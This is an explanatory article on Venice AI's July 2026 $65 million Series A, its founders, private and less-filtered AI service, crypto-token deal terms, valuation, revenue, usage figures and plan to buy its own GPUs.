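# Venice AI's $65 million funding round and the market for private AI

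## Venice AI and its July 2026 funding round

On 1 July 2026 Venice AI, which sells access to AI models through a chatbot app and a service for developers, announced that it had raised $65 million at an equity valuation of $1 billion. Dragonfly, an investment firm that specialises in cryptocurrency, led the round, which was the first time Venice had taken outside capital. The investors received shares, some of Venice's own crypto tokens (tradable units on a blockchain) and the right to buy more of the tokens, according to The Block's *Venice AI raises $65 million Series A at $1 billion equity valuation* (2026), which quoted a thread on X about the deal by Venice's founder and chief executive, Erik Voorhees.

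The round is a Series A, which usually means a startup's first large sale of shares to venture capital firms. Many startups reach this stage after raising a smaller "seed" round and are still losing money. Venice had no earlier outside investors and says it made a profit in the first quarter of 2026. The valuation also makes Venice a "unicorn", a private company worth $1 billion or more. That figure values all of Venice's shares at the price a handful of buyers agreed to pay for a small part of the company. It excludes the market value of Venice's crypto tokens.

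When Venice launched in May 2024, Voorhees was its sole investor and said it could do without external funding, according to The Block's *ShapeShift founder Erik Voorhees launches generative AI platform Venice* (2024). By July 2026 his aims had grown to include a mass-market app and a platform for "at least a few hundred million people and several billion AI agents" (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own), and he wrote that this required capital. Venice intends to spend the money it raised on its first data centre, and on acquisitions, hiring and winning new customers.

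Some databases confuse Venice AI with another startup named Venice, formerly Valkyrie, which raised a Series A in the same year. The other Venice sells software that controls who can access a company's systems. Its Series A raised $25 million, according to RegTech Analyst's *Venice raises $33m to tackle AI-era access risks*.

### What Venice sells

Venice offers access to AI models, most of them made by other companies. Customers can type into the app, as with ChatGPT, or connect their own software through Venice's API, which lets one program send requests to another. The catalogue held more than 200 models for text, images, video and audio at the time of the round, according to SiliconANGLE's *Venice raises $65M at $1B valuation for private, uncensored AI* (2026). Venice now gives the number as more than 250 in its documentation, including more than 100 for text. The API takes requests in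 the same format as OpenAI's, so a developer can move a program written for OpenAI to Venice by changing the address, key and model name.

All of this is inference, the running of a trained model to produce an answer. Training ends before customers arrive, but inference happens every time a user sends a prompt (the text, image or file for the model to work on), and it uses graphics processors that somebody has to own or rent. Venice has so far rented them, which is why a data centre is at the top of its spending plans.

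Venice's catalogue includes both open-weight and closed models. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, the numbers set by training, so any company with suitable hardware can run the model without its maker seeing the prompts. The maker of a closed model does not release the parameters, so a prompt for OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude has to go to machines that OpenAI or Anthropic controls or has approved, even if another company sold the access. Venice arranges hosting for the open-weight models it offers and forwards requests for closed models without the customer's identity. Venice acknowledges in its documentation that the company behind a closed model can still read the prompt.

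AI companies bill text by the model token, which is roughly a short word or part of one. In 2026 Venice listed Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, at $0.85 per million model tokens of input and $4.66 per million of output. It listed Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.7 at $6 and $30. At those rates, a prompt of 1,000 model tokens with an answer of 500 cost about a third of a cent on Kimi and about two cents on Claude.

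Venice has also issued two crypto tokens, VVV and DIEM, which are different from the tokens that AI models process. Customers who lock up these crypto tokens receive an allowance of API use instead of paying for each request. The 1.3 trillion tokens that Venice says it processes each month are model tokens, while those it granted to Dragonfly and the other investors are VVV.

### The founders

Voorhees, born in 1984, made his name in cryptocurrency. In 2012 he launched SatoshiDice, a bitcoin gambling site, and sold it the next year for bitcoin then worth $11.5 million. In 2014 he paid $50,000 to settle a US Securities and Exchange Commission investigation into whether he had sold unregistered securities in the form of shares in the site.

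That same year he founded ShapeShift, an exchange where customers could swap cryptocurrencies without identifying themselves. In 2018 The Wall Street Journal traced nearly $90 million in suspected criminal proceeds through cryptocurrency exchanges and reported that ShapeShift had handled more of it than any other exchange with a US presence. ShapeShift began requiring identification that October. This history is relevant because Venice also tries to know as little as possible about what its customers do.

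Voorhees had long argued for a separation of money and state. In the essay he wrote to launch Venice, he extended the idea to AI, using the separation of church and state as a model (Axios, 2024). In a Bitcourier interview, he spoke of a "separation of mind and state" and argued that people who reject a monopoly over religion, speech or money should also reject one over intelligence (Chris, 2025).

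The slogan is aimed at governments, but the "weird, creepy, paternalistic censorship" that Voorhees complained of in the essay is largely the work of AI companies, which decide what their own models will refuse. Venice can compete with those companies, but its main defence against a government with a court order is to have little to hand over.

Jesse Proudman, Venice's Seattle-based president and chief technology officer, was a classmate of Voorhees at the University of Puget Sound in Tacoma, Washington. He founded Blue Box, a cloud-computing company that IBM bought in 2015, and then Strix Leviathan, a crypto trading startup. Strix Leviathan spun out Makara, which helped people invest in cryptocurrency and which the online investment adviser Betterment bought in 2022. Proudman spent about three years as a vice president at Betterment. In 2024 he began building Venice on nights and weekends,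 and he later left Betterment to work on it full-time, according to GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site.

Coverage of the round calls Proudman a co-founder, but reports from Venice's first year give him a smaller role. At the launch, The Block named two executives, Voorhees and the chief operating officer, Teana Baker-Taylor, who had come from Circle, an issuer of dollar-pegged crypto tokens. Early in 2025, GeekWire introduced Proudman as the chief technology officer and said he had connected with Voorhees the year before. These accounts could both be true if he was working on Venice in his spare time when it launched. In July 2026, GeekWire named six members of the leadership team, and Baker-Taylor was no longer among them.

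### From launch to Series A

Voorhees said at the launch that Venice was not a crypto app, although it accepted crypto payments and gave free premium accounts to holders of MOR, the token of another AI project, Morpheus. Venice introduced its own token eight months later.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | Voorhees launches the Venice app, for text and images |
| November 2024 | Venice opens an early version of its API |
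| January 2025 | Venice issues VVV |
| August 2025 | Venice introduces DIEM, its second crypto token |
| October 2025 | Venice adds video generation |
| First quarter of 2026 | Venice becomes profitable, by its own account |
| March 2026 | Venice adds encrypted modes |
| July 2026 | Venice announces the $65 million Series A |

The dates for the API, the crypto tokens and video come from *Venice AI*, an entry in IQ.wiki, an online encyclopedia of crypto projects. The month given for the encrypted modes comes from *Venice's New Encrypted AI Interface Models Enhance User Privacy* (Miller, 2026), a short news item dated 19 March.

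VVV had been trading for about 18 months when the venture investors came in. Voorhees presents this as the reverse of the usual sequence, according to The Defiant's *Venice Raises $65M Series A at $1B Valuation Led by Dragonfly*. Most crypto projects, he wrote, sell tokens to venture firms on undisclosed terms and promise to build the product afterwards. The public could buy VVV well before Dragonfly received any, but VVV is not a share in the company, and Venice's shares had no outside owners until July 2026.

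Venice is a small company for its valuation. It had six employees at launch and about 45 at the time of the round, up from roughly 15 a year earlier, according to GeekWire. GeekWire had also reported about 20 employees in early 2025, so either the staff shrank for a time or the counts were imprecise. The employees work remotely, six of them in Seattle, and the company has no office.

### The investors

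SiliconANGLE gave the longest list of investors, with eight names. Four are crypto investors: Dragonfly, North Island Ventures, Archetype and Coinbase Ventures, the investment arm of the largest US crypto exchange. Morgan Creek is harder to classify because it is a general asset manager whose venture arm, Morgan Creek Digital, backs blockchain companies.

The other three invest more widely. F-Prime Capital is a technology and health-care investor with ties to the fund manager Fidelity. Former American football player Joe Montana co-founded Liquid 2 Ventures, a seed fund in San Francisco. Founders' Co-op started in 2008 and backs young software companies in the Pacific Northwest, according to *Founders' Co-op*, an entry in Teaserclub's investor database. It probably invested more because of Proudman's two decades in Seattle than because of VVV.

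The lead investor normally negotiates a round's price, and a crypto firm led this one. That may help explain why the deal was made up partly of crypto tokens, which many general venture funds are not set up to hold. It also limits what an outsider can infer from the $1 billion valuation. Dragonfly and its peers judged Venice to be worth that much, and none of the big venture firms behind the leading AI laboratories is among the listed investors.

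Some of the praise came from interested parties. Brian Armstrong, chief executive of Coinbase, called Venice "important infrastructure for freedom", The Defiant reported. Coinbase's venture arm had just invested in Venice, and Venice's VVV token runs on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase built.

### Privacy and few restrictions

Venice makes its customers two promises. It will keep their conversations private, and it will put few limits on what they can ask for.

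People now ask chatbots about illnesses, lawsuits, job offers and marriages, and a few companies store those conversations in their databases. Proudman told GeekWire that a single breach, disgruntled employee, subpoena or change in government policy would be enough to end their privacy. Venice says that it does not log prompts or answers on its servers, and that conversation history stays on the user's device. Its stated principle, on the *Privacy* page of its documentation, is to "avoid collecting this information in the first place".

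If Venice keeps this promise, a thief who breaks into its servers will find no old conversations. The promise protects a prompt less while it is being processed. In the ordinary modes, the prompt is readable when it reaches the machine that runs the model, and a customer cannot check from outside that nobody keeps a copy. The protection therefore varies with the model. Venice describes four modes, ranging from hiding the customer's identity from the model's provider to encrypting the prompt on the customer's device.

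The promise also covers a smaller share of Venice's models than it once did. When Proudman told GeekWire in early 2025 that Venice retained no model inputs or outputs, the service ran on open-weight models. It has since added closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which decide for themselves what data they keep. Venice itself may still retain nothing, but a customer who picks Claude also relies on Anthropic's handling of the data.

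Venice's second promise is fewer refusals. The large AI companies train their models to turn down some requests and add filters that catch others. Venice removes many of these filters. It has also used a system prompt, a set of instructions the model receives before the user's message, that told models to "speak freely and reduce concerns about offending people". On The Lars Larson Show, an American talk-radio programme, Proudman compared Venice to a library or a search engine, where adults may look up what they like. He also says Venice has some safeguards against abuse and illegal activity.

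How far Venice can keep this promise also depends on the model. Venice can choose open-weight models that rarely refuse requests, and it can write the instructions they run with, but it cannot retrain Claude or GPT or turn off filters that run on Anthropic's or OpenAI's machines. A customer who wants an unrestricted answer will therefore mostly use open-weight models.

Venice calls itself an "AI safety company", arguing that surveillance of people's thoughts is more dangerous than anything they might type. Even if surveillance is dangerous, storing no conversations makes misuse harder to catch. AI companies usually catch it by searching past conversations for patterns, which Venice cannot do. It can still block a request as it arrives, if it chooses to run a filter, but it has much less evidence when someone spreads a harmful project over weeks of innocent-looking questions.

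## What the investors paid and what they received

Dragonfly and the other investors paid $65 million and received 8.98% of Venice's shares, a grant of 1.5 million VVV, and warrants on another 5 million VVV. Voorhees gave these terms in his thread on X, and The Block and The Defiant reported the same figures.

A warrant is a right to buy something later at a price fixed now. CoinList (2025), a company that runs crypto token sales, wrote to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that a token warrant, like a warrant on shares, gives its holder "the right, but not the obligation" to buy. Venice's investors have eight years, until mid-2034, to use their warrants. If they buy all 5 million VVV, they will pay Venice about $66.5 million, or $13.30 per token, bringing the total raised to about $131.5 million.

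The warrant price of $13.30 was close to the market price. VVV traded at $13.80 on the day of the announcement, up 11.6% from about $12.37 a day earlier. Neither outlet reported when the two sides agreed on the warrant price, which matters because the crypto token had risen more than 700% since the start of the year.

The investors pay nothing more for the 1.5 million VVV in the grant. At $13.30 each, they were worth $19.95 million, nearly a third of the cash Venice received.

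### When the investors can sell

The investors cannot sell any of this VVV for a year. From July 2027, it unlocks in equal daily amounts over three years (linear vesting). For 6.5 million VVV, that is about 5,940 a day. Voorhees rounded this to 6,000 and said it was about 0.2% of daily trading, which implies that about 3 million VVV were traded each day.

Comparing the deal with trading volume makes it look small, because traders can pass the same VVV back and forth many times in a day. A more useful measure is how much the deal would add to the VVV held outside Venice. Venice owned more than 30 million of the roughly 80 million VVV in existence, which left about 50 million with everyone else. The VVV for the warrants comes out of Venice's holding. If the grant does too, the deal could eventually increase the amount held by others by 13%.

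New VVV also enters the market each year as rewards for holders who lock theirs up. In *Venice*, an analysis for the crypto investment firm Spartan Group, Forster and Koh (2026) put this issuance at 3 million a year in August and said it would fall to 2 million in October. The investors' VVV would unlock at about 2.2 million a year, so from mid-2027 it could roughly double the amount of VVV entering the market each year.

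The daily figure also assumes that investors exercise their warrants as soon as each batch unlocks. They have a reason to wait, since a warrant costs nothing to keep and exercising it early means paying the $13.30 sooner. If they do wait, only the grant, about 1,370 VVV a day, reaches the market at first. Everything will have unlocked by mid-2030, and the investors will then have four more years in which they could exercise many warrants at once.

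### How the package changes with the price of VVV

The shares are an 8.98% stake whatever happens to VVV, but the rest of the package can be worth very little or more than the investors paid for everything. The table shows the value of the rest at several VVV prices, ignoring the lock. Warrant values are after subtracting the $13.30 exercise price.

| Price of VVV | Grant | Warrants | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
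| $5.00 | $7.5 million | nothing | $7.5 million |
| $13.30 (warrant price) | $20.0 million | nothing | $20.0 million |
| $13.80 (1 July 2026) | $20.7 million | $2.5 million | $23.2 million |
| $20.23 | $30.3 million | $34.7 million | $65.0 million |
| $34.00 (September 2026 record, approximate) | $51.0 million | $103.5 million | $154.5 million |

If VVV trades below $13.30, the investors would leave the warrants unused, so each one-dollar fall in its price costs them $1.5 million. Above $13.30, each one-dollar rise earns them $6.5 million. At $20.23, the VVV alone covers the $65 million they paid, so they have in effect received their shares for free.

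VVV passed that price within three months of the announcement. At its record price of about $34 in September, the grant and the warrants together were worth more than twice what the investors had paid. The gain was only on paper, because the investors could not sell any of the VVV until the following July, and the price could fall a long way before then.

If VVV is at $34, the warrants oblige Venice to hand over VVV worth $170 million for $66.5 million. At $5, the investors would not exercise the warrants, so Venice would keep the VVV but not receive the $66.5 million. The deal can therefore bring in at most $131.5 million. Venice cannot safely plan a data centre around the second half of that money, because the investors decide whether and when to pay it.

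### Does the $1 billion valuation add up?

Venture investors usually quote a "post-money" valuation, which is the value of all a company's shares after the new money is in. *Crypto Private Financings Snapshot* (Payne, 2026), a weekly review from Architect Partners, listed Venice's $1 billion valuation as post-money. At that valuation, $65 million would buy 6.5% of the company. The investors received 8.98%, or 38% more shares than their cash would buy at that valuation. They also received the VVV.

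At a valuation of $1 billion, an 8.98% stake would be worth $89.8 million. The gap widens if the $1 billion is a "pre-money" figure, the value before the new cash arrives. The company would then be worth $1.065 billion after the round, and the stake would be worth $95.6 million.

The company's valuation can also be calculated from the $65 million in cash. Subtracting $19.95 million for the VVV grant leaves $45.05 million for the 8.98% stake, which implies a valuation of about $500 million. If the VVV is counted as free, the implied valuation is about $724 million.

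Both results are approximate. An investor would pay less for VVV that it cannot sell for a year or more, and a lower value for the grant raises the answer back towards $724 million. The warrants lower it, because a right that lasts eight years has value even when the market price is no higher than the exercise price.

The warrants are hard to value. Traders often price such rights with the Black–Scholes formula, which uses the current price, the exercise price, the time left, interest rates and volatility, or how much the asset's price swings. With an interest rate of 4% and yearly volatility of 60%, which is low for something that had just risen eightfold in six months, the formula gives about $9.30 per warrant, or $46 million for all of them. Adding the grant brings the VVV side of the deal to about $67 million. That is more than the investors paid in total, which would imply a negative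 price for the shares.

The investors surely did not see it that way. The formula assumes that the holder can trade the asset freely, which a lock prevents, and this version leaves out the rewards people earn by locking up VVV. Both make the warrants look too valuable. Still, the warrants could easily have been worth tens of millions of dollars, and any such value reduces the price the investors effectively paid for the shares.

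None of the published accounts explains why the $1 billion valuation is higher than the one implied by the 8.98% stake. The Block attributed the $1 billion to Voorhees and reported the stake beside it without relating the two. Payne called the valuation post-money but did not give the size of the stake. Archetype's *Self-Sovereign Intelligence* (2026), an announcement by one of the investors, disclosed neither the valuation nor the terms. The $1 billion may rest on a definition that Venice has not made public, but under the terms it has disclosed, the investors bought in at a lower valuation.

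### Why headline valuations can mislead

Venice's headline valuation is hard to reconcile with the deal's terms, which is not unusual for a startup. The standard calculation multiplies the price of the newest shares by the number of shares of every kind, including options the company has not yet issued. This works when all the shares are alike, but in startups they seldom are, because new investors tend to negotiate protections that founders and employees do not have.

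*Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality* (Gornall and Strebulaev, 2017) illustrates the effect with the payments company Square. In October 2014 Square sold 9.7 million new shares at $15.46 each. Multiplying that price by all 388 million of its shares gave a post-money valuation of $6 billion. But Square promised the buyers of the new shares at least $15.46 a share if another company bought it and at least $18.56 if it went public, and they would be paid before anyone else.

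Square went public the next year at $9 a share, and because of those promises, the 2014 investors received extra shares until they had $18.56 worth for each one they had bought. They had paid $15.46 for a share with this protection, and the headline valuation treated every other share as if it had the same protection. Gornall and Strebulaev estimated with their model that the company was worth $2.2 billion at the time of the 2014 round.

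Gornall and Strebulaev (2020) applied the model to 135 American unicorns, using the terms in the companies' legal filings. In the published version of the study, they found that reported valuations were on average 48% above fair value. After the adjustment, 65 of the companies, almost half, fell below $1 billion. They estimated that ordinary shares, which founders and employees usually hold, were 56% overvalued.

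A company's headline valuation can rise while its fair value falls. In August 2008, after several failed launches and during a financial crisis, the rocket company SpaceX raised money at a valuation 36% above its previous round's, having promised the new investors twice their money back. Gornall and Strebulaev estimate that its fair value had fallen by 67%.

These are estimates from a model, and the 48% average does not apply to Venice. The typical company in the sample had eight classes of shares from successive rounds, whereas Venice had never sold shares to outsiders before. The general point still applies. Investors who receive something besides ordinary shares, such as the guarantees Square's investors received or the VVV Venice's received, will pay more per share, and the headline calculation applies that higher price to the whole company.

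The investors may also have received the right to take their money back first if Venice is sold. Venture investors commonly get this right, but the reports of Venice's round do not mention it. If a buyer paid $200 million for Venice, an 8.98% stake would bring in about $18 million, while the right to the original investment would bring in $65 million.

A newer practice among AI startups separates the headline valuation from the price more directly. The lead investor buys at one valuation and a second batch of shares sells at a much higher one, often within weeks, according to *The Art of the Two-Step*, an article by a Foley & Lardner lawyer who works on such deals. StrictlyVC, a venture capital newsletter, reported that Redpoint bought a smaller portion of its stake in the startup Aaru at a $1 billion valuation and the rest at a lower one, which allowed Aaru to call itself a unicorn. Another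 investor, Jason Shuman of Primary Ventures, told the newsletter that a huge headline number also scares venture firms away from backing a startup's rivals. Neither The Block nor The Defiant reported a second price for Venice's shares, so there is no evidence that its round worked this way.

### The complaint that VVV went too cheaply

Some people concluded from the same figures that Venice had sold its VVV for too little. Voorhees replied on X that the deal could bring in $131 million for 6.5 million VVV locked for four years, according to The Defiant's *ShapeShift's Voorhees Defends Venice Token Terms After Critics Call Deal Underpriced*.

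His figures work out at $20.23 per VVV, which is 47% above the market price on the day, but they count all of the money as payment for VVV and none as payment for 8.98% of the company. At the headline valuation of $1 billion, the investors would have received $89.8 million of shares and about $20 million of VVV, plus the warrants, for $65 million. The critics have a point, because if the VVV fetched a good price, the shares must have sold for much less than the headline implies.

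"Locked for four years" also somewhat overstates the restriction. The first VVV unlocks after one year and the last after four, with an average wait of two and a half years. About half of the $131 million depends on the investors choosing to exercise.

The warrant price gives Voorhees a better defence. The investors did not get a deep discount on the 5 million VVV, since $13.30 was roughly the exchange price that day. The warrants do, however, give them eight years to decide whether to buy at that price.

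### Why Venice sold shares

Venice could have raised the money by selling some of its own VVV. "We don't want to sell the token," Voorhees wrote, adding that neither the company nor its team had ever sold any. As the largest holder, Venice would lose the most if the price fell. At $13.80 per token, it would have had to sell about 4.7 million VVV to raise $65 million, and probably more, since a sale that large would tend to lower the price.

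The deal Venice made instead commits it to part with up to 6.5 million VVV. This postpones the sale of the tokens and leaves most of the decision to the investors. The delay gives the market at least a year's notice, and Venice will receive another $66.5 million if the investors exercise all the warrants. Venice also gave up 8.98% of the company, which a plain sale of VVV would not have required.

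Voorhees argued that VVV holders would also benefit. He wrote that owning hardware should raise Venice's gross margins, making it feasible to buy and destroy ("burn") more VVV. The size of that benefit depends on how much of any extra profit Venice spends this way.

His objection to crypto's usual pre-sales, in which venture firms buy at a low price and the public buys later, also explains why he left those firms until last. VVV already had a public price, so anyone could compare the $13.30 the investors paid with what other buyers were paying, which is impossible before a token starts trading. People who bought at the start of 2026 paid less than $1.75.

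Many VVV holders were unhappy all the same. Forster and Koh wrote that the round caused "significant dissent" because holders had come to see themselves as close to shareholders. Holders accepted that Venice would need to reinvest much of its revenue, but they had believed that VVV was the main thing tying the company's interests to their own. The share sale made clear that others owned the business. Forster and Koh wrote that VVV holders have no claim on Venice's assets and no governance rights.

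Dragonfly and the other investors own shares and have rights to VVV, so they stand to gain whether Venice keeps its profits or spends them on burning VVV. Someone who holds only VVV gains directly from the burning.

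## Customers, revenue and the plan to own hardware

Venice had run-rate revenue of more than $70 million when the investors bought their shares, according to The Block. Run-rate revenue is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, so Venice was taking in about $5.8 million a month but may not yet have earned $70 million in any twelve months. Voorhees said this made Venice the largest company by revenue where AI and crypto overlap, The Defiant reported. Venice also claims it made a profit in the first quarter, but neither The Block nor SiliconANGLE reported how much.

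### Subscriptions and paid API use

Venice earns money from monthly or yearly app subscriptions and from developers who pay for each use of the API. The monthly prices below come from *All Venice AI Plans & Pricing*, a page that the price tracker CostBench last checked on 13 November 2026. The yearly prices come from Datawallet's *Venice AI Explained*.

| Plan | Per month | Per year | Monthly credits | Face value of credits |
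|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | $0 | none listed | |
| Pro | $18 | $180 | 100 | $1 |
| Pro Plus | $68 | $735 | 7,500 | $75 |
| Max | $200 | $2,160 | 22,500 | $225 |

The face values assume that a credit is worth one cent, the rate a customer gave in *New Subscription Tier*, a post on Venice's feedback board. Pro includes unlimited text and up to 1,000 images a day, but customers need credits for video and some of the more expensive text models. In *Don't charge extra credits for Text Models on Pro Plan*, a daily user complained that a subscription loses its value if text costs extra.

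At one cent per credit, the two more expensive plans include credits worth more than the subscription. A Max customer who pays by the year spends $180 a month and receives $225 of credits. Venice can still make money on that customer if they leave some credits unused or spend them on models that cost Venice much less than it charges. A customer who spends every credit on Claude could easily cost Venice more than the subscription brings in.

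Developers pay per model token, usually from a prepaid dollar balance. Venice gets this cash upfront, but under normal accounting it becomes revenue only as the customer uses the credit. A program can also pay for each request in USDC, a cryptocurrency pegged to the dollar. If an account has several kinds of credit, Venice deducts the daily allowance that comes with DIEM first and dollars last, so some API use brings in no new money.

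About 8% of Venice's users pay in crypto, according to TechCrunch, though their share of revenue could be quite different. Delphi Digital, a crypto research firm, noted that people can also get Pro by locking up 100 VVV, and it is unclear whether the 8% includes them. The figure is low for a company with two crypto tokens and mostly crypto investors, which suggests that most customers came for the chatbot.

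### What each answer costs Venice

Venice has two large costs in serving customers: renting GPUs (graphics processors) to run open-weight models, and paying the makers of closed ones. Neither amount is public, but Venice's prices give some idea of where it can make a profit. Venice charged these rates on 1 December 2026, in dollars per million model tokens.

| Model | Type | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
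| Claude Fable 5.2 | Closed | $8.00 | $40.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Closed | $8.00 | $40.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | $4.00 | $20.00 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, encrypted | Open-weight | $2.50 | $12.50 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open-weight | $2.00 | $10.00 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Open-weight | $0.30 | $1.20 |
| GPT OSS 120B | Open-weight | $0.07 | $0.30 |

Closed models bring in far more revenue per model token, but Venice probably keeps little of it. Earlier in 2026 it charged $6 for input and $30 for output on Claude Opus 4.7. By December it had cut these prices to $5 and $25. It charged the same for Opus 4.5, which Anthropic itself launched at those prices. Unless Venice gets a volume discount, it now earns almost nothing on some Claude requests. It would struggle to raise its prices, because other resellers also charge what the makers do. DigitalOcean, a cloud company, promises in *Inference Pricing*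 to match the makers' published rates.

With open-weight models, Venice sets the price and keeps whatever is left after paying for the hardware. It can also charge for extras such as encryption, which adds 25% to the price of Kimi K3.1 Pro but is free on GLM 5.3, another open-weight model. Competition limits these prices because any company with enough GPUs can offer the same models.

### How many people use Venice

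Reports give three user counts for Venice: "3 million users", "3 million active users" and "3.5 million registered users". The Block quoted the source of the first figure, Venice's statement that it reached 3 million users in April 2026. SiliconANGLE reported the 3.5 million registered users in July.

A registered user is anyone who has opened an account, even if they used Venice only once. This count almost always rises because people rarely delete accounts. An active user has used the service within some period, such as a day or a month, and the number means little unless that period is given. The April and July figures are consistent if both count accounts and people opened half a million more in between. In that case, the word "active" probably comes from a loose retelling of the April figure.

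An anonymous website, Crypto AI Tracker, listed about 1.3 million registered users and 50,000 daily users for March, without giving a source for either number. If the registration figure were right, registrations would have more than doubled within weeks, so it was probably out of date. The daily figure looks low because the tracker also listed 12 million visits to Venice's website that month, citing the traffic-measurement firm Similarweb. That works out to almost eight visits a day for each daily user. Many visitors may never have signed in, but the daily figure is still too uncertain to rely on.

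Revenue gives a better idea of how many people pay. If all $70 million came from Pro subscribers paying the cheaper yearly price of $180, Venice would have about 390,000 subscribers, or 11% of registered users. Some of the money comes from the API and more expensive plans, so the number of paying subscribers is probably well below 390,000.

### How much they use it

SiliconANGLE reported in July that Venice processed 1.3 trillion model tokens a month, or about 43 billion a day. Another figure in circulation, 85 billion a day (roughly 2.6 trillion a month), is about twice as high, so the two cannot describe the same traffic in the same month.

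The lower number may be older. According to Crypto AI Tracker, Voorhees wrote on X on 10 February that Venice was processing 45 billion model tokens a day, double the number from six days earlier. That rate works out at 1.35 trillion a month. But with swings that large, the daily figure could describe one very busy day, and multiplying it by 30 would then exaggerate the monthly total.

Revenue is hard to infer from either number. Dividing $70 million by a year of traffic at 1.3 trillion model tokens a month gives about $4.50 per million tokens. That is more than Venice charges for input on Claude Opus 5.5 and 15 times what it charges on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. At 85 billion tokens a day, the result is about $2.25. Since input usually makes up most of the text a model processes, subscriptions, images and video probably account for a good part of Venice's income.

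EconoTimes' *Seven Crypto-Native AI Providers Processed 226 Billion Tokens a Day in October* (2026) reports Venice's usage through OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many AI providers. Venice handled about 87 billion model tokens a day there in October 2026 and about 120 billion by mid-November, according to the article, which does not name the source of its data.

These numbers leave out people who use Venice's own app and developers who connect to it directly, so comparing them with the July total can give only a minimum growth rate. If Venice handled 43 billion a day from all sources in July, its traffic had at least doubled by October, when OpenRouter alone sent it twice that amount. If the July total was 85 billion, the October figure does not prove any growth, but the mid-November figure does.

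Venice was the largest of the seven crypto-related providers in the data, with 38% of their October total. It still accounts for a small part of the traffic on OpenRouter, which handled 137 trillion model tokens in one week in early September, nearly 20 trillion a day. Venice's October traffic was less than 0.5% of that. OpenRouter had also grown 20-fold since the start of the year, while the seven providers together had grown 7.5-fold by October.

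Customers who arrive through OpenRouter are also easier to lose than subscribers, because a developer can switch to a cheaper host of the same open-weight model without rewriting anything. The revenue from their traffic depends heavily on which models they choose. If Venice billed 120 billion model tokens a day as plain input, it would take in about $1.1 million a month on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash or $14.4 million on Claude Opus 5.5, though most of the $14.4 million would go to Anthropic.

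### Is $1 billion a high price?

The $1 billion valuation of Venice's shares was about 14 times its run-rate revenue. But the company also owns more than 30 million VVV, and 30 million VVV were worth $414 million at the announcement-day price of $13.80. Subtracting that leaves $586 million for the rest of the business, or about 8 times run-rate revenue.

This makes the business look cheaper than it was, because Venice could not turn its VVV into $414 million. It would have to sell 30 million VVV, more than half as much as everyone else held at the time, and the price would probably collapse long before it finished. Venice would probably owe tax on the proceeds, and it has promised up to 6.5 million VVV to the investors. The price of VVV also depends partly on Venice's own success, so the holding would tend to lose value just when the company most needed money. Counting the VVV at half the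 market price values the rest of the business at about 11 times run-rate revenue.

The multiple is lower if the valuation is based on what the investors paid for their 8.98% stake. That price implied a company worth roughly $500 million to $724 million, or 7 to 10 times run-rate revenue. Subtracting all $414 million of Venice's VVV from the lower figure would leave $86 million, little more than one year's revenue for a company that was growing and said it was profitable. The investors more likely valued the VVV at much less than its market price. In September, when VVV reached about $34, Venice's holding was worth more than $1 billion on paper, more than the company's headline valuation in July.

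Other companies that run AI models for customers have raised much larger sums. Baseten sells software that businesses use to run models in their own products, and Fireworks AI is a close competitor. The table's 2026 figures come from Dina (2026), *Baseten valuation could hit $30bn in a $2bn, two-price round*, and its 2025 figures come from Garfinkle (2025), *Baseten, AI inference unicorn, raises $150 million at $2.15 billion valuation*.

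| Company | Date | Amount raised | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseten | September 2025 | $150 million | $2.15 billion |
| Baseten | June 2026 | $1.5 billion | $13 billion |
| Venice | July 2026 | $65 million | $1 billion |
| Fireworks AI | July 2026 | $1.5 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Baseten (planned) | Reported October 2026 | about $2 billion | $26 billion and $30 billion |

The planned Baseten round has two valuations because investors would buy at two prices, as they did at Aaru. Dina did not give revenue for Baseten or Fireworks, so their multiples cannot be compared with Venice's. But Baseten said in June that its revenue had grown 20 times in a year, and investors will pay a high multiple for such growth. Baseten also sells to businesses, which tend to spend more and stay longer than people paying $18 a month for an app.

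Venice's $65 million round was small for its industry. Even DeepInfra, a less prominent inference company, raised $107 million to expand its computing capacity, according to its law firm, Fenwick.

### Why Venice wants its own data centre

According to The Block, Voorhees argued that owning GPUs instead of renting them would secure capacity in a "coming resource squeeze" and raise gross margins, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers. In June 2026, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that a worldwide shortage of computing capacity had already made GPUs "extremely expensive".

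The price of renting a GPU covers the owner's hardware, electricity and staff, plus a profit. If Venice owns the GPU, it avoids paying that profit but takes on the risk that the machine will sit idle or go out of date. Suppose a GPU costs $50,000, including its share of the server and network, plus $0.50 an hour to run, and that Venice could rent one on demand for $3 an hour. The table shows what each hour of useful work costs on the GPU Venice owns.

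| Useful life | Busy all the time | Busy 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | $1.93 | $3.21 |
| 3 years | $2.40 | $4.00 |
| 2 years | $3.35 | $5.59 |

In this example, owning a GPU costs about a third less than renting one if it is always busy for four years. Owning costs more if the GPU is busy only 60% of the time, or if newer chips make it uncompetitive after two years. Demand for a chatbot rises and falls during the day, so Venice could sensibly own enough GPUs for the quietest hours and rent the rest. Because an idle GPU earns nothing, Venice could also fill spare hours with traffic from OpenRouter, even at low prices.

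Hardware can also lose value because the price of AI keeps falling. Venice charges $3.75 for input and $18.75 for output on Kimi K3, but only $2 and $10 on its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Lower prices do no harm if a new model needs less computing for each answer, because the same GPU can then produce more answers. But if competition is forcing prices down, Venice would earn less from hardware it has already paid for, whereas a company that rents can return its machines when the contract ends.

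GPU makers and their large customers rarely publish prices, so any estimate of what $65 million would buy is rough. At $40,000 to $80,000 per GPU, including servers and networking, Venice could buy about 800 to 1,600 GPUs with the full amount, or 400 to 800 if it spent half on its other plans. It could buy more if it rented space for them than if it constructed a building.

Even 1,000 GPUs could do a lot of Venice's work. To process 1.3 trillion model tokens a month, each would need to average about 500 a second. A modern GPU can do that with many open-weight models because it handles many requests at once. Handling the traffic that came through OpenRouter in mid-November would require nearly 1,400 a second from each GPU, before counting Venice's own customers or any images and video. The data centre could therefore replace a good part of what Venice rented in July but may already be small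 for what it needs now.

### Dependence on closed-model companies

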